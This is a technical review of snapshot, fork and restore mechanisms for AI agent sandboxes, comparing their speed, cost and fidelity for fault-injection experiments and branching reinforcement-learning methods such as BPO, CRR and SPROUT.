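A virtual-machine snapshot saves the memory of an entire simulated computer, including its operating system. Together with a disk snapshot from the same moment, it captures everything inside the machine, including terminals and background jobs, but not remote services.

Snapshots are slow because they capture so much. Dong and colleagues tested CubeSandbox and E2B, two agent sandboxes that use virtual machines. CubeSandbox spent 84% of its snapshot time on the machine's memory. In both systems, more than half of the restore time passed between the machine resuming and the agent inside it responding.

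#### Forking from a frozen template

Operating systems can fork a process, which creates a second process that shares the first one's memory until either changes it. The fork copies only the index of where the memory is, so it can take milliseconds even for a large process.

DeltaBox takes a snapshot after each action by forking the agent's process inside the sandbox and keeping the new process frozen as a template. To restore the state, it forks the template and switches to the matching file layers. It also saves the process with CRIU in the background, in case it has to delete the template to free memory.

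A plain fork copies only one thread and can't safely copy live network connections. DeltaBox therefore keeps the connections to the language model in a separate process and falls back on CRIU when the agent has other threads or programs running. Memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots when Dong and colleagues deleted none of the templates.

DeltaBox's most useful feature for a fault experiment is that it can make many copies from one template. It created up to 64 at a time, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, and a branch point with four continuations per arm needs only eight. But all the copies run inside one virtual machine and share any files outside the task's own directory, so a clean continuation could affect a faulted one through a temporary file. An experimenter would have to move such files into the task directory or use separate machines.

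#### Forking a live container

A template fork suits a single process, but a complex tool may run many threads and programs at once. *TimeTravelContainer* forks the whole container, the isolated group of processes and files in which the tool runs. It builds on gVisor, which reimplements the Linux kernel as an ordinary program. gVisor holds the records of processes, open files and internal connections as its own data, so it can copy them without administrator rights or changes to the real kernel.

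The main tests used Cadence Innovus, a chip-design tool that is slow to load. The conventional method, saving the tool's work to disk and loading it in a new process, took 86.5 seconds for a smaller design and 185.7 seconds for a larger one. Forking the running container took 1.03 and 3.01 seconds. The tests did not run a language model or compare the system with CRIU or DeltaBox. The gain would be much smaller for a tool that starts in a second.

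Sharing memory also allows more continuations to run at once. After some independent work, six copies of the smaller design that shared memory used 12.2 GB, compared with 27.9 GB for six loaded separately. Across all the tests, sharing reduced memory use by 24% to 72%, with smaller reductions as the copies changed more of their data.

#### Replaying recorded actions

If no snapshot is available, you can rebuild the state by replaying the recorded actions without calling the model, as Wang, Ge and colleagues did in *VERSE*. Replay needs no special support from the operating system and rebuilds processes as well as files, but an action may behave differently the second time.

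Chai and colleagues warn that screen-based replays can drift because of animations, slow-loading pages and other timing differences. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating a command interrupted partway can apply its effect twice. In Dong and colleagues' tests, replay took 14.2 seconds on average, with 51% of that time spent repeating actions and 45% spent restarting the agent's process and reloading its data.

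Replay works best in small amounts. DeltaBox has an optional setting that skips the full snapshot after commands that only read files, such as a text search, and reruns those commands on restore. In one test, these commands accounted for 77% of all snapshots.

### The mechanisms on the same tasks

Dong and colleagues timed the main approaches on recorded tree searches over SWE-bench Verified tasks. An average search involved about 26 snapshots and 28 restores. The tests ran on a 96-core server with fast solid-state storage, and each DeltaBox virtual machine had four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. The times are averages in milliseconds:

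| Method | Snapshot | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copied files and replayed actions | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker virtual-machine snapshots with disk snapshots | 648 | 2,568 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 | 610 |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 | 1.9 |

The replay method takes 313 milliseconds to copy the files, but it does this once per search, not at every step. DeltaBox's 10.8 milliseconds exclude the CRIU dump, which continues in the background. If the template is gone, DeltaBox restores from that dump in 9.3 milliseconds.

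Dong and colleagues measured their own system, DeltaBox, on tasks that suit it. The agent's process was usually simple enough to fork, and DeltaBox restored it inside a machine that was already running, while the virtual-machine methods had to restore a whole virtual machine. The methods would probably rank the same on other coding tasks, but the speed ratios between them might change. A restore that is 400 milliseconds faster also matters little if the continuation after it takes ten minutes.

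### Remote services

None of the mechanisms above can reverse a change on someone else's server. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only sandboxes that block writes to outside systems. Planarian instead records how to undo each change.

Planarian places a proxy between the agent and the remote service. When the agent changes a database, the proxy saves the affected rows, makes the change, and then records which rows it touched, all in one transaction. A rollback undoes these changes in reverse order, restores local files with ZFS, a copy-on-write file system, and restores local processes with CRIU. The proxy rejects any request it can't undo. The prototype handles database commands and assumes nobody else is changing the same records.

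Undoing changes lets an agent go back, but it doesn't create a second copy of the database, so two continuations running at once would see each other's changes. Planarian therefore cuts a forked sandbox off from the remote service unless the service can create its own branches, as some databases can. Without such a database, a fault experiment with four continuations in each of its two arms would have to run all eight one after another, rolling back after each.

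Planarian's rollback also leaves the conversation unchanged so that the agent remembers its failed attempts. This helps an agent search for a solution but would spoil a fault experiment, because the agent in each continuation would remember what happened in the previous ones. The experimenter would have to restore the saved conversation separately.

Guo and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs, including the delays while the model generated text, to measure how much time Planarian adds. Taking a snapshot after every tool call or database request, and rolling back at the end, added 1% on nine system-administration tasks, less than 3% on 16 software-build tasks, and 3% on 50 database tasks. Full snapshots with the same container software, Podman, added 20% on the system-administration tasks and 59% on the software-build tasks. Planarian adds so little time partly because the model is slow,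 which lets it save most of the state while the model is writing.

### Saving while the model writes

Belayer also takes its snapshot while the model generates its next action. After a tool call returns, it pauses the container, archives the writable file layer, saves the processes with CRIU, and marks the snapshot as usable only when both parts are complete. If the snapshot finishes before the model does, the agent loses no time.

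Since Belayer exists to recover from crashes, it doesn't need a snapshot at every step. It takes one only if

p × C ≥ expected value of max(c − R, 0)

where p is the chance of a crash during a step, C is the time it would take to redo the unsaved work, c is the time the snapshot takes, and R is the time the model will still spend writing. The left side is the time that a snapshot can be expected to save, and the right side is the delay that the agent would notice.

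Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with a snapshot after every action, in 128 training episodes with a 1% chance of a crash at each step. The increase in running time is relative to episodes with no crashes and no snapshots:

| Storage | Rule | Snapshots | Average time per snapshot | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | Every action | 1,143 | 39 s | 276.7% |
| Hard disk | Belayer's rule | 46 | 14 s | 21.6% |
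| Solid-state drive | Every action | 674 | 7.4 s | 12.5% |
| Solid-state drive | Belayer's rule | 179 | 5.4 s | 2.1% |

On the solid-state drive, snapshots after every action took 4,975 seconds in total; the model was writing during all but 98 of those seconds. The running times include recovery from the crashes, so not all of the increase comes from snapshots.

Belayer's snapshots take seconds and DeltaBox's take milliseconds, largely because Belayer writes out the full memory of the container's processes each time. Belayer also ran many episodes on the same machines, which probably slowed its snapshots further.

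Zhou and colleagues checked that restored states were correct by running three scripted sequences of actions and killing the container at random moments. In 530 trials, the container came back from a snapshot and finished the sequence, and each time the final files and a 16 MB block of test memory matched those of an uninterrupted run. The scripts contained no browser or database, so the result applies mainly to simple command-line work.

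In a fault experiment, the experimenter usually doesn't know at which step the agent will call the chosen tool. One option is to hold the call when it comes and take the snapshot then. The agent has to wait for the whole snapshot, but only once per branch point. The other option is to save after every step, while the model is writing, and keep only the last snapshot before the call. This avoids most of the wait but puts more load on the disk, which nearly quadrupled the running time in Belayer's hard-disk test.

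### What a common evaluation tool saves

Most researchers will start with the snapshot feature of their existing evaluation tool. One widely used tool is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. According to its documentation page *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect saves the agent's messages and other registered state, chosen directories in the sandbox, and its own record of events. It does not save process memory, running tools or side effects outside the sandbox.

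By default, Inspect saves only the sandbox user's home directory unless the researcher names other paths, so a package installed elsewhere is missing after a restore. It never saves directories named ".cache", even inside the chosen paths. Researchers who write their own agents must also register each variable they want to keep.

Inspect restores the count of tokens, turns and time already used, which a fault experiment needs. It does not restore limits that apply only to part of a run.

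UK AISI designed Inspect's snapshot feature for long evaluations that crash. The documentation describes resuming a run from the latest snapshot, not starting several copies from one. By default, Inspect saves a snapshot after every 500,000 tokens, waiting until the current turn ends, and deletes the snapshots when the evaluation succeeds. A researcher can set it to save after every turn and keep the files, but would have to write the code that starts the clean and faulted arms.

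## When does branching cost less than full episodes?

Branching avoids rerunning the steps before the fault but adds a restore to every continuation. It saves the most when the fault comes late in the episode and a restore takes little time compared with the steps it replaces.

### The cost in steps

Suppose an episode has T steps, the fault comes at step t, and the experimenter wants N final scores, counting both arms. Full episodes cost

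N × T

Branching runs the prefix once and takes one snapshot. Each continuation then costs one restore plus the remaining steps, for a total of

t + s + N × (T − t + r)

Here s and r are the times taken by a snapshot and a restore, converted into steps. If a step takes 7 seconds, a 14-second restore counts as 2 steps.

As N grows, the prefix and the snapshot spread over more continuations, and the saving (the cost of full episodes divided by the cost of branching) approaches a ceiling:

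ceiling = T / (T − t + r)

In the 50-step example with a fault at step 40 and a restore worth 2 steps, the ceiling is 50 / 12, or about 4.2. With a fault at step 5, it is 50 / 47, or about 1.06.

Branching costs less than full episodes as long as

r < t − (t + s) / N

With eight continuations and a snapshot worth one step, a restore at step 40 could cost almost 35 steps before full episodes became cheaper. At step 5 the limit is 4.25 steps, and with only one continuation per arm it falls to 2. The table gives the saving for different faults, with s = 1 and r = 2:

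| Fault at step | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 1.54 | 2.92 | 4.03 | 4.17 |
| 45 | 1.67 | 3.92 | 6.70 | 7.14 |

Counting a restore as two steps is a cautious estimate. In *Branching Policy Optimization*, an average episode on SWE-bench Verified took 182 seconds and had at most 25 tool calls, so a step took at least 7 seconds. Most of the restores that Dong and colleagues timed took under 3 seconds, less than half a step. Only replay, at 14.2 seconds, took about as long as two steps.

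Replay also takes longer when the fault comes later. In the phone and computer environments of Chai and colleagues, repeating ten recorded actions took 11 to 16 seconds. At that speed, repeating 40 actions would take 45 to 63 seconds, as long as six to nine steps, and would lower the ceiling at step 40 from 4.2 to about 3.

Branching saves compute but not waiting time. With enough machines, an experimenter can run all the full episodes at once and finish in the time one episode takes. Branching takes slightly longer, because the continuations can't start until the prefix and the snapshot are complete.

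### Averaging over many states

Estimating a fault's average effect requires many branch points, each with its own prefix, so an experimenter can't reuse one prefix for hundreds of continuations. In the running example, the design that takes the fewest steps has 51 branch points with four continuations per arm. It takes 6,120 steps, not counting snapshots and restores, while full episodes take 18,000, about 2.9 times as many.

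A continuation, including its share of the prefix, takes 15 steps, compared with 50 for a full episode. That alone would reduce the total number of steps by a factor of 3.3. But the design needs 408 continuations, compared with 360 episodes for the full-episode method, because continuations from the same state partly repeat the same information. Counting one step for each snapshot and two for each restore brings the total to 6,987 steps and lowers the reduction to a factor of 2.6. Four continuations per arm is still the best number with these steps included.

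For the fault at step 5, with steps counted the same way, branching takes 15,600 steps and full episodes take 1.15 times as many. This ratio is slightly above the ceiling of 1.06, which assumes that both methods use the same number of scores. Branching needs only 312 continuations here because a clean run and a faulted run from the same state differ less by chance than two separate episodes do.

Branching saves more steps when many episodes never reach the fault. If only 71% reach it, the full-episode method takes 25,400 steps. Branching loses one episode each time the agent never makes the chosen call, which adds about 21 episodes, or 1,050 steps. The full-episode method then takes 3.2 times as many steps as branching, up from 2.6.

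### What a count of steps leaves out

#### Uneven steps and scoring

The duration of one recorded prefix is a poor estimate of the time branching saves, because an agent that starts over doesn't repeat its earlier steps exactly and may finish them faster. In *RippleCP*, coding agents finished their tasks in three or four logged steps, and the first step took 74% of the working time. A snapshot after that step protected 156.5 seconds of work but saved only 100 seconds of recovery time after a crash. A second snapshot one step later protected 41.8 seconds of work and saved no measurable time. An experimenter should time several full episodes rather than rely on the duration of one prefix.

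The verifier also has to score every continuation, however short. If scoring takes the equivalent of v steps, the ceiling becomes (T + v) / (T − t + r + v). With v = 5, the ceiling at step 40 drops from 4.2 to 3.2. Long test suites can lower the ceiling more than restores do.

#### Reading the conversation again

A restored continuation may also have to reprocess the whole conversation, unless the model server still has that computation cached. *TripleKV* (2026) cites a finding that 84.6–99.5% of the tokens agents send to the model are already cached when the cache has enough space.

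Branching reduces the number of tokens processed only if the continuations share the cache. Suppose the conversation has 80,000 tokens when it branches at step 40 and 100,000 at the end. If eight continuations each start from the first token, they process 800,000 tokens in total, as many as eight full episodes. If they share the cached prefix, they process the first 80,000 tokens once and another 20,000 each, for a total of 240,000.

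The two arms of a fault experiment can share a cache because their conversations are the same up to the tool result. Servers can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs, so an experimenter who injected a fault by editing an old message would lose the cache from that point on. In *EfficientAgent* (2026), the share of tokens found in the cache fell from 96.5% to 51–61% when agent software rewrote earlier parts of the conversation to shorten it.

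Reusing a cached prefix soon saves compute. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports that, for a small model, loading a cached text took 9 to 50 times less compute than processing it again, and caching was worthwhile by the second reading. The main drawback is memory use. In *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), agent requests accumulated between 9,000 and 374,000 tokens, which took up 3 to 134 GB of cache for the model GLM-4.7. *DualPath* (2026) notes that training leaves less space because other data moves into the same main memory while the agents run. All the continuations from a branch point can share one copy of the prefix, so it helps to run them together, soon after the prefix.

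Liu and colleagues compared SPROUT, which restarts failed attempts from saved states, with four independent attempts per task on 113 coding tasks. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, SPROUT used 64% fewer steps but only 52% fewer tokens, counting input and output. It averaged about 178,000 tokens per step, compared with 135,000 for the independent attempts. One likely reason is that branches resume when the conversation is already long, but SPROUT's total also includes the tokens the model used to review its failures.

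Leaving out the conversation would save the agent from reading it, but the agent then has to work out again what it was doing. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, restored complete sandboxes and gave each one to a new agent with an empty conversation. They compared this with fresh attempts at the same tasks, giving each method a budget of one million tokens. The fresh attempts solved 17 of 25 cases, and the agents in restored sandboxes solved 6. In one run that Graviet and Shah inspected, the agent in the restored sandbox used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 tokens over 11 steps.

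Poorly chosen snapshots and splitting the budget between the original run and its branches also contributed to the gap. In a task built around a database outside the code repository, agents solved four of five cases from restored sandboxes and none from fresh starts. A fault experiment has to restore the conversation anyway.

#### Idle GPUs

A restore may use little compute itself but keep expensive GPUs waiting. Dong and colleagues express this as the share of time that the GPUs are busy:

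busy share = (G + L) / (S + G + L)

where S is the time spent creating sandboxes, G the time spent generating text, and L the time spent updating the model. For batches of 16 and 64 episodes, they calculated a busy share of 95–97% with DeltaBox, 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox. These figures combine separate measurements for a 7-billion-parameter model and don't come from a complete training run.

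*Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, found much less waiting of this kind in practice. In three production runs, the GPUs that update the model spent 65–78% of their time waiting for data. But in 3,734 updates the researchers traced, waiting for an agent's sandbox accounted for at most 0.9% of the time. Running the tests took 8–11% with one test suite and 38% with two. The difference is most likely due to the length of the work. In Dong and colleagues' test, updating the model on 64 episodes took only 4.5 seconds, so a few seconds of sandbox creation made up a large share of the total.

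Slow continuations can also keep GPUs waiting. Liu and colleagues handle this by starting one extra continuation in each group and keeping the first three to finish. A fault experiment can't do this. A fault often makes the agent retry and take longer, so discarding the slowest runs would remove some of those the fault harmed most.

#### Prefixes that cost nothing extra

Training already runs full episodes, so if the experimenter saves snapshots during them, the prefixes need no extra compute and each branch point adds only s + N × (T − t + r).

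When the prefixes don't have to be run, there is little reason to take several continuations per arm from the same state, and taking one uses the fewest steps. The running example would then need 156 branch points and 3,900 steps. Full episodes would take 4.6 times as many steps. CRR collected 24,000 full episodes in one training run, so finding 156 prefixes would be easy.

The snapshots still take time, though, and the branches should run before the weights change much.

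### What BPO and CRR measured

The two training methods that restore sandboxes report very different costs for branching. *Branching Policy Optimization* puts the overhead at a few percent. The table also gives the hours that each method took to reach GRPO's final success rate:

| Environment | Time per snapshot | Average episode | Reported overhead | BPO (hours) | GRPO (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
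| WebShop | 0.042 s | 11.4 s | 0.6% | 8.2 | 13.5 |
| ALFWorld | 0.138 s | 9.1 s | 2.4% | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.92 s | 182 s | 4.2% | 47.6 | 74.1 |

The 4.2% is the time for four snapshots divided by the time for one episode: 4 × 1.92 / 182. The same calculation gives 1.5% for WebShop and 6.1% for ALFWorld, so the two smaller figures must be based on some other assumption. The calculation also leaves out restores. BPO needs one for every added sibling, so four branch points with three added siblings at each require 12 restores as well as the four snapshots.

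Dividing by the length of a single episode overstates the overhead, because the 12 siblings also take time to run. If a restore takes as long as a snapshot and an average sibling runs for half an episode, snapshots and restores together would take about 31 seconds out of 1,300, or 2.4%. BPO's overhead is therefore probably small unless its restores are much slower than its snapshots.

The training hours include sandbox overhead, so they should cover the restores. BPO took 33–39% less time than GRPO to reach the same success rate, but it also needed about 39% fewer updates, so the hours reflect better learning as well as the time spent sampling.

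#### Forking in CRR

Li and colleagues measured the parts of CRR separately. The table gives the time for a batch of 64 full episodes on eight H100 GPUs, with up to four forks per episode:

| Part of the work | GRPO (s) | CRR (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Generating full episodes | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Testing them | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Forking sandboxes | 0 | 36.2 |
| Generating the continuations | 0 | 28.1 |
| Testing the continuations | 0 | 6.3 |
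| Updating the model | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| Total | 100.1 | 170.9 |

Forking took longer than running the continuations that followed. In BPO's table, it added 41% to the time for generating and testing full episodes.

Part of the gap between 41% and 4.2% exists because CRR's figure covers everything between choosing a step and having a sandbox ready to run, while BPO's covers only saving the state. CRR also forks far more often. It starts with eight full episodes per task and can fork each one four times, for up to 256 forks per batch, whereas BPO takes about four snapshots per task.

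All of CRR's forks run on the same machine, and they seem to slow each other down. In a separate test of the fork system, doubling the parallel workers from 8 to 16 raised throughput by only 5%. BPO ran its sandboxes on a separate set of 32 processor cores. Neither paper reports how long a single restore takes, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from restores and how much from queueing.

The ratio of 36.2 to 28.1 seconds also depends on the length of CRR's continuations, which averaged about a seventh of a full episode. The same forking time would be small compared with continuations of several minutes.

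#### The full ledger

Li and colleagues also accounted for all the GPU time in a complete training run:

| | GRPO | CRR |
|---|---|---|
| Full episodes (H100-hours) | 164 | 164 |
| Forks and continuations (H100-hours) | 0 | 133 |
| Updating the model (H100-hours) | 24 | 24 |
| Total (H100-hours) | 188 | 321 |
| Elapsed time on eight GPUs (hours) | 23.5 | 40.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 36.4 | 41.7 |

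Both methods collected 24,000 full episodes, but CRR used 1.7 times as much compute as GRPO. Even with the same 40 hours, GRPO reached only 36.7%.

Multiplying the batch timings by the 375 batches gives 17.8 hours for CRR, less than half of the actual 40.1, because the timings leave out starting sandboxes, waiting in queues and retrying failed operations. An experimenter who budgets from published restore times is likely to underestimate in the same way, and a small pilot of the whole procedure would give a better estimate.

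Based on the ledger, each continuation in CRR took about 5 GPU-seconds, including its fork and tests, if CRR made its maximum of 96,000 forks. A full episode took about 25. If continuations could replace full episodes, branching would cut GPU time by a factor of almost five, not counting the prefix. The batch timings imply a factor of about ten if forking took no time, so forking roughly halves the possible gain. If CRR made far fewer forks than its maximum, each continuation took longer and the real saving would be smaller.

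#### How expensive can forks become?

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues artificially raised the cost of saving, restoring and replaying. Each training run had 48 H100-hours, so more expensive forks left less time for full episodes:

| Cost of forking | Full episodes completed | CRR (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | about 6,000 | 36.2 | 33.4 |
| Doubled | about 4,312 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
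| Quadrupled | about 2,760 | 33.2 | 33.4 |

CRR's advantage disappeared between twice and four times the measured cost. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact point is uncertain.

It is also unclear what the multiplier covers, but it seems to include running the continuations as well as forking. Li and colleagues' formula for the cost per episode implies that the multiplied part makes up 39% of the total at the measured cost. This is close to the 41% of batch time that forks, continuations and their tests take together, while forking alone takes 21%. If the multiplier does include the continuations, forking alone would have to become roughly three to seven times slower to have the same effect.

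This limit applies to CRR's training method but not to fault experiments. CRR adds its continuations to a complete set of full episodes, so every extra second of forking reduces the number of episodes the policy can learn from. In a fault experiment, continuations replace full episodes. With CRR's timings, forking would have to be almost nine times slower for a continuation to take as long as a full episode, again not counting the prefix.

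### When branches replace episodes in training

SPROUT's training procedure is closer to a fault experiment in this respect. Ordinary GRPO ran eight independent attempts at each task. Liu and colleagues instead ran two full attempts and three continuations from each, for the same total. The time per training step, including restores, failure reviews and model updates, fell by 39.5%, from 3.77 to 2.28 hours.

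If time depends mostly on run length, an average continuation took a little under half as long as a full attempt. The saving is modest because only four runs shared each prefix, counting the original attempt, and many branch points probably came around the middle of the task. With s = 1 and r = 2, the cost model gives a similar saving, a factor of 1.4, for eight continuations from step 20 of a 50-step episode.

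SPROUT's larger savings at solving tasks don't predict what a fault experiment would save. With Kimi K3, SPROUT solved 98.2% of the 113 coding tasks using a third of the tokens that four independent attempts used. It branched only from failed attempts, gave the new branches a corrected first action, and stopped as soon as one succeeded. These choices help to find a solution with fewer tokens, but each would bias an estimate of the policy's success rate. A fault experiment has to run every planned continuation, even after one succeeds.

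## What goes wrong when the restored state differs from the original?

The efficiency comparisons rely on a continuation from a restored sandbox behaving like a continuation of the original run. If it doesn't, branching uses fewer resources but estimates the wrong quantity. The size of the error depends on whether the differences average out over many samples and whether they affect the clean and faulted arms equally.

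### What a faithful restore means

*Branching Policy Optimization* (BPO) formally assumes that saving and restoring any state the policy reaches preserves its transition distribution, meaning that each action leads to each possible result with the same probability as in the original. The environment may be random, and the restored sandbox doesn't have to match the original bit for bit. The proofs that BPO's advantages are unbiased and have low variance depend on this assumption. The researchers measured how long snapshots take, but they did not test whether the restored states behave like the originals.

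Li and colleagues call a sandbox forkable at horizon h if any fixed sequence of h actions gives the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. Their proof for CRR requires this to hold for all the steps that remain before the limit. The two conditions are equivalent if the state includes everything that can affect a later result. But BPO treats the state as a text view of the sandbox, such as its shell history, files and web page, which would leave out an expiry time stored on a server. If a login expires five steps after the restore, the first few commands will give the right results, so a quick check will miss the problem.

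For a fault experiment, let s be the original state at the branch point and s′ the restored one. The experiment measures V(s′) − V(s′ after f) instead of V(s) − V(s after f), so

error = [V(s′) − V(s)] − [V(s′ after f) − V(s after f)]

The first bracket is the change that restoring makes to the clean arm's value, and the second is the change it makes to the faulted arm's value. If restoring lowers both by the same amount, the error is zero. An estimate of the fault effect can therefore be accurate even when restoring changes the state in a way that would bias an estimate of V(s) alone.

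The cancellation works only if both arms start from restored copies. In BPO, one of the K siblings is the original run, which never went through a restore. Suppose there are four siblings, their actions are equally good, and restoring lowers the chance of success by 0.10. The original action would look 0.10 better than the average of the others, and each restored action would look about 0.03 worse. CRR has the same weakness, since it compares an uninterrupted run with a restored one. Running a new clean arm from the snapshot avoids this problem.

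### Which errors average out?

In the running example, a fault lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.40, and one clean score minus one faulted score has variance 0.45. Suppose imperfect restoration also shifts the estimated effect by 0.10 in the same direction every time. The total error is the square root of the squared shift plus the sampling variance:

| Continuations per arm | Error from sampling alone | Total error with a shift of 0.10 |
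|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The shift in the estimated effect caused by an inaccurate restore hardly matters with ten continuations per arm, because random variation is much larger. With a thousand per arm, the shift accounts for almost all of the error, and the narrow confidence interval would exclude the true effect.

The remedy depends on where the error arises. Some errors vary between copies, for example when background processes finish in a different order, and running more continuations averages these out. Other errors are in the snapshot itself. If a background process was halfway through writing a file, every copy will contain half a file, and more continuations from that snapshot will repeat the error. Adding branch points can help if such errors sometimes favour one arm and sometimes the other. More samples won't remove an error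 that favours the same arm at every branch point, such as one caused by a snapshot method that always loses running servers.

Restore errors that hit copies at random can still bias the estimated effect. If 10% of restored copies in each arm lose their database connection and fail the task, the clean arm's success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.63 and the faulted arm's from 0.40 to 0.36. The estimated effect then shrinks by a tenth, from 0.30 to 0.27.

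Reusing one sandbox for all the continuations can also let one continuation affect the next. Dong and colleagues point out that two coding-agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the code repository with Git, which restores files but does not stop running processes. If a clean continuation starts a test server and the experimenter then resets the files for a faulted one, the faulted agent may find that server still running the old code. Running the clean and faulted continuations in random order spreads such leftovers across both arms, and giving each continuation its own copy of the sandbox avoids them.

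### An expired login

Damage that is identical in both arms can still distort the estimate. Suppose an agent logged in to an airline's website before the branch point, and the site ends the session when a restored copy reconnects. Logging in again takes three steps, and booking the flight takes six. The fault is a timeout that takes two more steps to retry. Assume the agent always succeeds if it has enough steps.

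In the original state, the agent needs 6 steps without the fault and 8 with it. In a restored copy it needs 9 and 11. The estimated effect then depends on how close the step limit is:

| Steps left at the branch point | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

With seven steps left, the timeout makes the task fail in the original run. But in the restored copies the agent has to log in again and runs out of steps with or without the timeout, so the comparison shows no harm. With ten steps left, the timeout is harmless in the original run. In the restored copies, the agent has enough steps for the new login or the retry but not both, so the timeout seems to cause every failure.

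The lost login can hide a fault's effect in other ways. If the conversation doesn't include the password, the agent can't log in again, both arms fail, and every fault appears harmless. If the fault under study is a "session expired" error, the clean arm receives the same error and the two arms look alike. The lost login can also mimic a fault's effect when the experimenter uses uninterrupted episodes as the clean arm, because only the faulted runs then have to log in again.

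### Does re-feeding the conversation restore the model?

Restoring the language model's state seems easier than restoring the sandbox's, because feeding the conversation in again rebuilds the cached computation, but the model then gives slightly different probabilities for the next token. The difference comes from rounding, which depends on the order in which the processor adds numbers. That order depends on which other requests the server is processing and on whether the model reads a piece of text all at once or generates it token by token.

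Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how a difference between the restored and original states affects estimates of which tokens matter in a solution. Matteson sampled eight solutions to each GSM8K word problem and looked for tokens where the model's first choice was at most about 2.7 times as likely as its second. At each of these tokens, Matteson ran K continuations with the original token and K with the best alternative. The token's credit is the difference between the two success rates.

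Matteson computed each credit three times, with the same random seeds each time:

1. The first pass continued from the cached computation that the model had produced while it was writing the solution. The server's logs confirmed that the later runs of the experiment really did reuse the cache at every token tested.
2. The second pass submitted an identical batch of requests. Its disagreement with the first pass is the replica floor.
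3. The third pass cleared the cache and fed the text in again, as published methods do.

An estimate counts as changed if its sign differs from the first pass, including a change from zero to a positive or negative number. The table gives the share of changed estimates among tokens where at least one pass gave a credit other than zero:

| Setting | Changed after re-feeding (%) | Replica floor (%) | Difference (points) |
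|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, K = 4 | 33.8 | 15.1 | 18.7 |
| Same model, K = 8 | 35.7 | 10.4 | 25.3 |
| Same model, K = 16 | 36.8 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Same model, always choosing the likeliest token, K = 1 | 40.2 | 13.8 | 26.5 |
| A Qwen model trained with GRPO, K = 4 | 35.4 | 9.1 | 26.3 |
| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 48.6 | 20.8 | 27.8 |

Re-feeding changed the estimates 14 to 28 points more often than the replica floor. This measure is slightly biased toward a large gap, because re-feeding can add tokens to the comparison by producing a nonzero credit where the other passes gave zero. When Matteson counted only tokens with a nonzero credit in the first pass, the gap shrank to between 7 and 21 points.

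Two identical batches with identical seeds, sent seconds apart, disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates. A single measurement at one of these tokens is therefore unreliable even if the server resumes from the original cache.

Most changes were small, typically moving a credit between zero and the next possible value. Credits reversed completely between positive and negative in at most 6.2% of cases. In the main setting, re-feeding shifted the average credit by −0.011 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.006), so the errors are consistent with a mean of zero, and averages over many tokens should be largely unaffected.

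Lists of important tokens were less stable. Some published methods call a token "critical" if its credit exceeds a threshold, so Matteson applied a threshold of 0.5 and compared the lists from different passes. Overlap was measured as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. It ranged across the settings from 0.34 to 0.90 between the first pass and the re-feeding pass, and from 0.63 to 0.96 between the two identical passes. Whenever two passes disagreed about a token, at least one of the two estimates was within 1/K of the threshold, where a single changed outcome can decide whether the token is on the list.

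#### Removing the rounding differences

To confirm the cause, Matteson repeated the main setting with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that give the same result whatever else the server is processing. In this test of one model on ten problems, all three passes agreed on all 395 tokens, including their exact probabilities. The result also shows that the experiment's own code doesn't create differences, since such a bug would have appeared here too. The kernels make the server somewhat slower.

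The study used only one version of one model server, on one type of GPU, and always ran the passes in the same order. It had no second re-feeding pass, so it did not measure how much two re-fed runs differ from each other. Matteson develops a tool for saving a model server's exact state and discloses this as a conflict of interest. However, the paper's first recommendation is to use the batch-invariant kernels, which other developers produced.

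Matteson tested choices of single tokens in short mathematics solutions, not tool faults, so the percentages don't carry over to fault experiments. Sharing seeds across the passes also exposes small rounding differences that random variation would otherwise hide. A fault experiment gives each continuation its own seed, so its runs differ anyway. A rounding difference there works much like a change of seed and should add very little to the noise the experimenter already counts. Both arms re-feed the same conversation up to the tool result, so part of any consistent shift should cancel.

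This is reassuring for estimates of a fault's average effect, but less so for claims about one state or for choosing faults by a threshold. It is also unclear whether the errors still average to zero in an 80,000-token agent conversation, which is far longer than a GSM8K solution.

### How CRR keeps its environments repeatable

Differences in the environment are harder to remove, because a sandbox can contain any program. Li and colleagues dealt with much of the problem by screening their tasks. They ran each candidate task's tests on its known correct solution three times, each time in a separate sandbox with a different random seed and a shuffled test order. They kept the task only if all three runs gave the same results.

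This filter removed 6.8% of the tasks in SWE-Gym and 9.4% of those in SWE-rebench, leaving 3,472 tasks for training. Most of the 166 tasks removed from SWE-Gym had tests that depended on the order in which Python iterates over a set, randomized hashes, or the computer's time zone.

Three reruns catch very unstable tasks but miss many that are only slightly unstable. If a task's tests give a different result one time in ten, all three runs will agree about 73% of the time. The filter also tests only the correct solution, whereas an agent's half-finished patch may run code whose behaviour varies. And since each rerun starts in a new sandbox, the filter can't detect errors caused by saving and restoring a sandbox mid-episode.

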